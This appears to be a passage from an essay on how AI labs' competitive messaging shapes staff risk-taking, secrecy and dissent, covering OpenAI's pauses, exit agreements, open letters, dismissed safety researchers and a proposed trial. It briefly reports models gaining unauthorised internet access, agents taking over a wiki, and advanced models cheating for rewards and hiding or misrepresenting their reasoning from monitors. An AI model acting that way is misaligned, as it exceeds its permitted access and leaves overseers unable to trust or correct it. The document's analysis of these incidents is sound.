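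OpenAI describes a second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from November 2026. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Altman still told staff that October that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind, so a laboratory can evidently stop for a fault while its leader talks about rivals. But the pause lasted less than two weeks, so it doesn't show what OpenAI would do about a fault that took six months to fix.

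Speaking out against racing did not guarantee caution either. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) cites OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability". He meant a contest to build models whose reasoning humans can't follow well enough to catch misbehaviour. Two days later OpenAI released Astra, which the company said was harder to monitor. The model must have been nearly ready when Pachocki spoke, so the release doesn't prove he was insincere, but his statement did not delay it.

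### What former employees could not say

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an exit agreement. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that the agreement banned them from disparaging the company for the rest of their lives and from mentioning that the ban existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

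Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI was telling former employees that it released them from the ban.

The agreement was effective because people had money at stake, and a director who called the work an exploration could have used the same contract. Competition may have given people more to lose by speaking, because shares in a company that leads a valuable market are worth more. The clause applied only to people who left, but it could also have discouraged current staff from speaking, since they knew they might leave one day. Although it was never enforced, it could still have had an effect, because people who signed to protect their shares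 had already agreed to keep quiet.

Competition and the value of the shares changed little in the week OpenAI gave up the clause, so publicity is a more likely cause. The company also depended on researchers who had joined because they believed in its mission, and a secret ban on criticism was hard to defend to them.

### What outsiders could see

OpenAI became more open to some outsiders as the competition intensified. After the Hugging Face break-in, it gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, six days inside the company. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) notes that critics thought six days was too short. In September, Altman called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea". The same month, Anthropic said it would let groups such as METR check its safety practices.

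OpenAI was slow to tell the public about accidents. Turner, Scorah and Koch, some of whom advocate for whistleblowers, say that OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and that it kept at least one incident quiet for weeks. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, also took over a German wiki, and Nolan writes that the company reportedly knew about this for months. Altman conceded that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked. By early October it had alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaving agents.

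Competition is a poor explanation for this silence, because the news that agents had taken over a wiki would not help a rival build a better model. OpenAI had more to fear from regulators, lawsuits and worried customers. Its engineers may also have needed time to work out what had happened. Competition is a better reason to protect technical details, such as how the company's computing infrastructure works. Security is another reason, since hackers could also use those details.

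This only partly fits the theories, which predicted that talk of a race would make a laboratory hide more from its rivals but covered inspectors less. A laboratory that wants to keep its lead has reason to worry that inspectors will pass on its secrets, but it may also need inspections to convince governments and customers that its models are safe.

### From thirteen signatures to more than a thousand

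Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems much smarter than humans, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research. He thought OpenAI was failing to do what its description of its work required, not that the description was wrong. He joined Anthropic within two weeks, so resigning did not end his career.

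The next month, current and former staff of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were too weak because those protections focus on illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the staff were not yet regulated. Two years later, staff published a much larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

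| | Right to Warn, June 2024 | Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 13 | More than 1,100 |
| Current OpenAI staff | Four, all anonymous | 394, including the chief scientist and the chief research officer |
| Addressed to | AI companies | The US government |
| Request | Freedom to criticise employers, and to report risks without retaliation | Support for an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development |

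The 2026 letter had 1,134 signatories on the day of publication (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,300 by September. Far more people signed it than signed the 2024 letter, but signing in 2024 took more courage. The 2024 signatories were asking their employers to give up power over them. The 2026 signatories asked a government for help, accused no company of wrongdoing, and signed alongside Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Employees could sign whether they thought their own laboratory should stop training tomorrow or was doing everything right.

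The signatories wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Several used the race metaphor themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI argued that developers should slow down together, describing the world as "locked in a deadly race" and comparing its possible end to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Laura Weidinger of Google warned against "a mindless race". Brin used the same metaphor to ask for longer hours, but it can also support a request for delay if the speaker emphasizes the danger of racing instead of the prize.

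John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement would help establish "common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. His reasoning matches the coordination game, in which a laboratory runs its tests only if it expects the other to do the same. A public statement might raise that expectation, although this one's description of intense pressure could also lower it.

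### A resignation that colleagues endorsed

Before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 7 September 2026, researchers had left OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings, some within a single week in February 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). When Coxon resigned, people who were staying also spoke up.

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". By his account, OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. If he is right, knowing the danger does not make people slow down when they think a rival's victory would be even more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the same when enmity is high. But Coxon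 was giving his impressions of two companies, and a critic who has just resigned may describe both harshly.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon that staff seriously believed AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reports that researchers who spoke to the American broadcaster NPR that month also thought companies were too focused on racing.

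Hubinger and Marks confirmed Coxon's premises more than his verdict, since neither accuses Anthropic of acting irresponsibly in the posts that Nolan quotes. Anthropic has always said that AI could be catastrophic, so repeating this in public was less risky for them than it would be at a company that denied it. It was still unusual for senior staff to say that their own company had no plan for its central problem. Amodei, their chief executive, then published his essay calling for a slowdown, so their position was close to his.

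Their explanation combines three causes: the money a company can make by building, the competition that pushes it to build quickly, and a belief in its own responsibility that helps its staff feel right about both. Leaders' wording could strengthen that belief, but Anthropic's founders and many of its employees probably held it before they worked there.

### Three dismissals and two accounts

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around 1 October 2026. Two days earlier, according to Turner, Scorah and Koch, the company's president had signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. OpenAI's second pause ended at about the same time. The dismissals therefore came while the company was being unusually careful with its models.

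OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the company cited a thorough investigation. OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its work depended on "a high degree of trust". OpenAI published no details of what each person had done.

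In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak and colleagues describe three quite different cases:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The three write that nothing like it had happened before, that OpenAI was still making up its rules as it went along, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. He says he was told that the reason was how he had communicated with METR.
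- Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He says he was told that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked for its removal, but the IT department failed to do it. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

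Both sides have reason to favour their own version. A company can't easily publish evidence that someone shared its secrets without revealing those secrets, and researchers who overstepped a rule might sincerely remember it as unclear. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could be a legitimate secret. The three deny leaking a story to The Information about models that are harder to monitor, and say nobody asked them about a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo.

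If their account is right, the new technical danger created work that required close contact with outsiders, and OpenAI had not updated its rules to allow for it. If OpenAI's account is right, it enforced rules that any company with valuable secrets would have. Competition would matter in either case, because Balesni's project in particular involved discussing safety with people at rival companies, and staff who think of the work as a race could easily see this as disloyal. No public evidence shows that race talk influenced the decision, though OpenAI's appeal to trust resembles the appeals to loyalty that, in experiments, made people less willing to report wrongdoing.

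The law would probably not help the researchers. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, said that California protects whistleblowers from dismissal when they report to the government or inside their company, but not when they go to private organisations or the press. A California law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, added protection for employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks, but only when they report to the same kinds of recipient. It also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

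Bullock thought that disclosures to outside safety groups probably should not be protected. One argument for this is that a private group may handle secrets carelessly and doesn't answer to voters. The argument is weaker when the company has invited the group in, because an employee who talks to the evaluator is then doing what her employer asked. Even so, the employer may later decide that she said too much.

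Staff who remain can't see the investigation's file, so they will judge it by its outcome. Korbak and colleagues warn that if conduct that was normal one month leads to dismissal the next, everyone is "left guessing where the line is". They ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. Their claim that their former colleagues are now afraid is plausible, but people who have just been dismissed cannot easily measure that fear.

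### Fears about unreleased models

Dissent continued after the dismissals. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, described debates inside both companies. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted the companies to keep these models for internal use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones.

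The sources gave mainly technical reasons. Models trained by trial and error had become better at cheating to earn their rewards, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning from human monitors or misrepresented it. Researchers also feared that executives would put profits before safety, and several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

Marks had written in September that more senior employees were more concerned. He was describing AI developers generally, while the Axios sources were describing executives at particular companies, so both could be right. An executive can also be very worried about AI and still underestimate what a researcher saw in a recent test.

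OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. It added that it had recently delayed the early training of a model to improve security. The sources feared what executives would do, which is not evidence that the executives had already done it. Anonymous sources also can't show how many employees agree with them.

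The story changed slightly as it spread. Mills describes a fear that executives will choose profits. In *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*, The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of the Axios report, staff accuse managers of putting the drive to win the tech race first. Profit and competition are different motives, and a researcher who relied on the summary might conclude that the staff were complaining about a race.

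Threats should have united staff within both companies if a rival had been the only danger they saw. Staw and colleagues expected dissent when members of a group blame their own organisation or expect to lose. By late 2026 many employees were worried about models their own employers had built, and some expected everyone to lose. This could explain why open dissent grew as the competition intensified, even though time pressure should have discouraged it.

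### When the mission supports an objection

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their purpose as making powerful AI turn out well for humanity. Such language can help people excuse haste, as Coxon said it did at Anthropic, but employees can also hold their leaders to it. When Leike resigned from OpenAI, he wrote that the company was shouldering an enormous responsibility on behalf of all humanity and therefore had to put safety first.

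The dismissed researchers also appealed to OpenAI's mission, writing that they had acted in line with it and urging their former colleagues to "keep holding OpenAI to its mission". Near the end of the letter, they reproached the company with the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Hundreds of employees had posted those words three years earlier, in November 2023, to support Altman after the board dismissed him.

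People can object more easily when they quote the mission, because the objection looks loyal. If the director of the pump laboratory talks only about beating the rival, her engineer has to argue that a recall would make the company lose its market. But the engineer can use the director's own words to ask for the three weeks she wants if the director has spent a year talking about patients.

Hiring may also explain the dissent. A laboratory that promises to protect humanity attracts researchers who worry about humanity, and they might object whatever its leaders said. Senior staff at Meta also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, though Meta has emphasized a safety mission less than Anthropic has. A laboratory's mission may therefore affect which arguments dissenters use more than whether they dissent.

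Mission language also does not protect anyone from dismissal. It gives people a reason to object, but that does not make objecting safe, as Edmondson found among surgeons. When someone appeals to the mission and then loses her job, her colleagues learn that a good argument was not enough to protect her.

### The staff who said nothing

Most employees of AI companies have never resigned in public, spoken to a reporter or signed an open letter. Some think the risks are under control. Others may have raised a concern with a manager and got what they asked for. Still others may be afraid, or may need their salary or visa. None of these people leaves a public record, so outsiders can't tell how large each group is.

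This makes the growth of dissent hard to interpret. Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 people, 200 of them have serious concerns, and one in ten of those speaks publicly. Outsiders hear from 20 people, and the other 180 keep quiet. Two years later the models are more dangerous, 600 employees have serious concerns, and a few dismissals have reduced the share who speak to one in twenty. Outsiders now hear from 30 people and may conclude that the laboratory has become more open, even though worried employees are half as likely to speak and 570 of them keep quiet.

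The people who do speak out are also unusual. Kokotajlo was willing to risk most of his family's wealth, and Leike could count on finding another job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote their letter after they had been dismissed. Their reasons for speaking out might not persuade a junior engineer with a mortgage, who may also have different complaints.

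## What the findings imply for internal messages at AI laboratories

Leaders of AI laboratories can choose what they write to their staff, even though they can't choose whether they have rivals. The table lists the predicted effects of four common kinds of message, each compared with a neutral message sent under the same competition. The predictions about secrecy are the least certain, because none of the experiments on leaders' messages measured it.

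| Message | Risk tolerance | Secrecy | Voice | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch memo about a rival | Higher if staff learn that the rival is close or come to think only first place counts; otherwise little change | Higher towards the rival | Slightly lower | Moderate for risk, weak for the rest |
| All-staff talk on the mission | Little change; slightly higher if leaders credit staff with good they have already done | Lower if a rival's success would also serve the mission; higher if staff trust only their own laboratory | Better arguments for objecting, but little change in readiness to object | Moderate for voice, weak for the rest |
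| Manager's daily talk about deadlines | Lower if safety wins when the two conflict; higher if speed does | Unknown | Higher within the team if the manager also listens | Strong for risk, moderate for voice |
| Notice after an incident | Higher if readers credit the safeguards; lower if they see that luck prevented harm | Lower if leaders share the details | Higher if staff learn what came of their reports | Moderate for risk, weak for the rest |

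### Launch memos and talks on the mission

The experiment with structural biologists suggests that a memo about a rival is most likely to change behaviour when it contains news. Engineers at AI laboratories already read about their rivals' models every week, so the word "race" probably adds little unless their leader also exaggerates how close the rival is or how bad it would be to finish second.

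The timing of a message may also matter. *Decision-making and behavior fluidity* reports a laboratory experiment in which people rated finishing a project as increasingly important as it neared completion, and economic aims such as staying on budget as less important. They put the fewest additional resources into safety midway through. Staff who receive a launch memo in the last few weeks therefore need little urging to finish. A race memo halfway through could do more harm, because people may already be neglecting safety then.

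In Mumpower's experiment, general workers listed what could go wrong when sensitive equipment is moved. Coders scored the quality of each list from 0 to 3. The average was 1.65 after a warning full of metaphors, 1.11 after a warning without them, 1.20 after a neutral message and 1.15 after an optimistic one. The warning without metaphors did no better than the neutral message, and the optimistic message did little worse. A leader who likes metaphors could therefore use them in talks on the mission to describe how a model might fail.

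Experienced safety researchers may respond more like Mumpower's soldiers, whose plans did not improve with any of her messages. None of her messages made people more willing to disagree, either. A leader's talk might do that if it described a real objection that had delayed a launch and what happened to the person who raised it, but nobody has tested this.

### Managers' talk about deadlines

The factory trial makes the prediction about managers' daily talk the strongest in the table, at least for risk. Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022), in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, ran a second trial with people whose work is closer to that of an AI laboratory. It covered about 1,000 teams at the drug company Sandoz/Novartis, mostly in drug development and sales. Randomly chosen managers received emails that encouraged regular one-to-one meetings. Some of these managers also got a page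 of advice on asking about each person's needs and hopes, and others got one on removing obstacles to people's tasks. Managers in the control group were told only that the company was studying meeting habits.

After six weeks, psychological safety had risen 1.8 points more on a 100-point scale in the "needs" group than in the control group, or about 0.16 standard deviations. Teams that started with the lowest scores gained 4.4 points. Advice about tasks had no significant effect overall, though it helped teams that started with middling scores. Talk about deadlines is mostly about tasks, so a manager whose team is afraid of her may need to show interest in its members first.

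Castro and colleagues found improvements in how safe employees felt sharing feedback with colleagues and how much they thought their team valued different perspectives, but no effect on whether they felt free to speak their minds in the company without fear of negative consequences. An engineer who wants to stop a launch usually has to persuade people outside her team, so a good manager may not be enough.

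The prediction would also change if senior leaders punished managers for missing dates. Zohar and Polachek gave feedback only to the lowest level of management and recommend extending it upwards because senior managers set the priorities. A team leader at an AI laboratory may not be able to keep putting tests first if her own manager asks only about the launch.

### Notices after an incident

Suppose an AI agent under test sends a harmful request to another company's server, and the request fails because the server happens to be down. The laboratory could tell its staff that the request harmed no outside system, or that it would have gone through if the server had been running. Both statements are true, but they should affect staff differently.

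Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate later danger and make riskier decisions. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* explains their distinction between a "resilient" near miss, in which people's good work prevented an accident, and a "vulnerable" one, in which luck prevented it. Dillon-Merrill (2020) adds that people with different experiences of near misses judge the same facts about a hazard differently, so the facts alone may not make them act. An internal notice about a near miss should therefore explain both what happened and how close it came to causing harm.

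This advice does not apply if a safeguard did stop the request. Crediting luck would then be false, and staff might lose confidence in a protection that works. The notice should instead name the safeguard that worked and any that failed before it.

There is only weak evidence that a notice about one fault encourages people to report the next. *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals* found in survey data that better feedback and communication about errors went with about 17% higher odds of reporting more events, while general openness of communication had no significant association with reporting. However, staff who report more may simply receive more feedback. A notice that identified the person who made the mistake could discourage reporting.

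### A race memo rewritten

The chief executive of an invented laboratory is about to launch an agent called Heron, and a rival called Northfield has a similar product. Her first draft resembles some of the real memos that have leaked:

> Northfield is about to launch its new agent, and this is a race. Nobody remembers who came second. We have worked too hard to lose now, so I need everyone to do whatever it takes to get Heron out by 14 May. Let's win this.

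A better version would be longer and less exciting:

> Northfield has announced a new agent for June. We don't know how good it is. If it comes out before Heron, we expect to lose some sales this year but keep most of our customers. We plan to launch Heron on 14 May. We will not launch if it acts outside its permitted systems in any of the last 500 test runs and we can't explain why. The safety board set this condition in January, and the launch team can't change it. Priya Nair can stop the launch. She doesn't work on Heron, her pay doesn't depend on the date, and I can't overrule her. If you see anything that might count, tell her the same day, even if you think someone else already has. You don't need proof. If she stops the launch, we will release the version without internet access, which has passed its own tests, while we look for the cause.

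The memo's first paragraph replaces a slogan with facts about the competition. Scientists who lose races keep most of the citations they would have had, and experiments with games suggest that people behave worse when they expect others to. An accurate account of the stakes should therefore reduce needless haste. But if the chief executive expects to lose most of her customers, she should say so, even though the memo will then do less to calm people.

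The safety condition comes from a board, and someone outside the project makes the decision, because of experiments reported in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*. Senior executives tended to stay committed to new products that were failing. Giving them better information did little to help, and neither did asking them to set their own stopping rules at launch. Committing in advance to a predetermined rule worked better, as did bringing in a new person to decide whether to stop. The new person helped slightly more, but no remedy removed the bias completely. The products were failing commercially but were not dangerous, so the results may not fully carry over.

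The request to report a fault "even if you think someone else already has" addresses a common reason for silence. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019), in *The voice bystander effect*, found that employees were less willing to raise a problem when they thought several colleagues also knew about it. The researchers expected this especially where those colleagues got on well with managers, because each person could assume that somebody else would speak. According to Maryland Smith Research (2019), the pattern appeared among 132 employees of an electronics company and in experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults. It held even after the researchers controlled for whether people felt safe to speak. Staff at an AI laboratory could therefore leave a fault unreported even if they all notice it and feel safe to speak.

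In a survey, federal employees who worried that they lacked proof were less likely to report real wrongdoing, so the chief executive tells staff that they don't need proof to make a report. The survey can't show that removing the worry leads to more reports.

The memo's last paragraph gives the team something to release if Nair stops the launch. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes three months of observation at a water company, where repair crews often stopped work by handing a job to a better-equipped crew. The crews found this easy because the job would still get done, and they didn't think of it as a safety decision. Written procedures rarely made them stop, since the next crew would have faced the same requirement. An earlier focus group study, *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues,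 2018), found more support for formal policies, because workers could cite them as a reason to stop. The memo therefore includes both a rule and a fallback. The fallback helps only if it is safer than the launch it replaces, and a laboratory in a hurry may be tempted to test it less.

The memo's other changes rest on judgement alone, including the figure of 500 runs, the request to report on the same day, and the removal of "race" and "whatever it takes". No experiment has isolated the effect of either phrase in a launch memo. The promise that the chief executive can't overrule Nair has some support from the losses of Challenger and Titan, where the people who objected could not stop the launch or the dive, but investigators identified that weakness only in hindsight. Naming one person could also backfire if everyone else leaves the search for faults to her.

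### Whether better wording would only improve appearances

The chief executive could send the second memo and show it to inspectors while keeping a bonus that depends on 14 May. Zohar and Polachek describe how companies benefit from having a formal safety policy that wins approval from outsiders while managers protect daily production from the costs of following it. The memo might even do harm, because employees who doubted their employer's good cause said they were more likely to lie to their employer.

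This objection is serious. Mumpower's messages changed people's plans but not their willingness to dissent, and executives in the product experiments mostly did not benefit from their own stopping rules. If the chief executive changes only the wording of messages, the evidence gives little reason to expect safer launches.

Leaders don't always have to change formal incentives first. The factory became safer after supervisors received feedback on what they said, without any new bonuses. Managers at Sandoz/Novartis were free to ignore the emails, yet those who received the advice about needs held roughly a quarter more one-to-one meetings. In both trials, conduct changed when communication did, but nobody knows whether the same would happen at a laboratory with a rival a few weeks behind.

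The commitments are therefore the most valuable parts of the rewritten memo. Giving Nair the power to stop the launch changes who makes that decision, even if everyone's bonus stays the same, and staff can later check whether the chief executive kept her word. If a laboratory can make only one change, it should give someone that power rather than remove the word "race" from the memo.

### A trial inside laboratories

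A randomised trial could help researchers measure how much the wording itself affects safety. For six months, managers of a randomly chosen half of the teams would use the new kind of message about launches, deadlines and incidents, while the rest carried on as usual. The trial could not include talks by the chief executive, because everyone hears them. All teams would have the same launch conditions. Within each half, a second random draw would decide whether the head of each project or someone outside it could waive those conditions. Researchers could then compare the effect of changing the wording with the effect of changing who holds that authority.

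They would measure three things:

- concerns that staff raise with someone who could act on them, classified by readers who don't know which messages the team received
- near misses that staff report, compared with those that automatic monitoring records
- the share of launches for which somebody waives a safety condition

The number of teams matters more than the number of people, because members of a team share a manager and tend to answer alike. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

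1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of people in each team and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between teams. In the factory, m averaged 14 and ρ for safety climate was 0.14 before the programme. The design effect is then 1 + 13 × 0.14 = 2.82, so the 364 workers carried as much information as 364/2.82, or about 129, unrelated people.

The next table shows how many people and teams each half of the trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference in a survey score at the usual 5% significance threshold.

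| Difference, in standard deviations | Unrelated people per half | People per half, in teams of 14 | Teams per half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 33 | 91 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 177 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 1,107 | 80 |

The factory trial had 13 teams in each group, enough for the large effect it found but too few for the small effects that most experiments on wording suggest. Researchers should also allow for a rise in ρ, which reached 0.20 in the factory after the programme, perhaps because workers agreed more about their supervisors by then. At that value the design effect is 3.6, and detecting a difference of 0.2 would take 101 teams in each group, or 2,828 people in total. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees in 2025, so several laboratories might have to take part.

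Researchers could use the same teams to compare both wording and authority. Testing whether new wording works better when an outsider holds the authority would take about four times as many teams, if the effect of wording differed by 0.2 between teams with and without an outsider in authority. Researchers can reduce the number of teams needed for each test by measuring every team beforehand and adjusting for its starting score, as Castro and colleagues did.

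Waived conditions are harder to study because launches are rare. If each team has two launches during the trial and managers waive a condition for 20% of them, detecting a fall to 10% would take about 196 unrelated launches in each half. A correlation within teams (ρ) of 0.14 gives a design effect of 1.14, which raises the figure to 224 launches, or 112 teams, in each half. A small pilot should come first, because ρ for waivers and reports could be quite different from ρ for survey answers.

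### Spillover, ethics and rising reports

Engineers forward memos and eat lunch with people from other teams, so the teams that get the usual messages might pick up the new habits. The two halves of the trial would then become more alike, and the trial would understate the effect. Something like this may have happened in the factory, where workers in the control group also reported behaving more safely. Researchers could assign whole departments to one kind of message, but if departments had 56 people and ρ fell to 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 55 × 0.05 = 3.75, and the trial would need about a third more people.

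The trial would also raise ethical problems, because a failure could hurt people outside the laboratory who never agreed to take part. No team should receive a message that researchers expect to be worse than the usual ones, and nobody should invent a rival or an incident. An independent monitor should be able to end the trial early if one group starts launching unsafe models. Teams that kept the usual messages could switch to the new ones after the trial if the new ones worked.

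Staff also need protection, since an honest answer about a manager could damage their careers. Sandoz/Novartis received only team averages, and only for teams with at least five replies. An ethics board approved that trial, and managers in the two groups that received advice could opt out. To keep a laboratory from publishing whichever measure makes it look best, researchers should register their measures before they see results, as Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2021) did for *Psychological Safety and Engagement in Teams*.

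A rise in reported near misses could be good news. Suppose 100 near misses occur in one half of the laboratory and staff report 20, while 80 occur in the other half and staff report 40. The second half has twice as many reports but fewer near misses. AI laboratories already log much of what their agents do, so automatic monitoring would help researchers distinguish an increase in near misses from an increase in reporting. It would miss some events, but in both halves.

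The number of waivers is a better warning sign than the number of reports. If both rise, staff are pointing out problems and managers are launching anyway. Executives who see only the rise in reports might conclude that the new messages had made the teams careless, and staff who heard this would soon report less.
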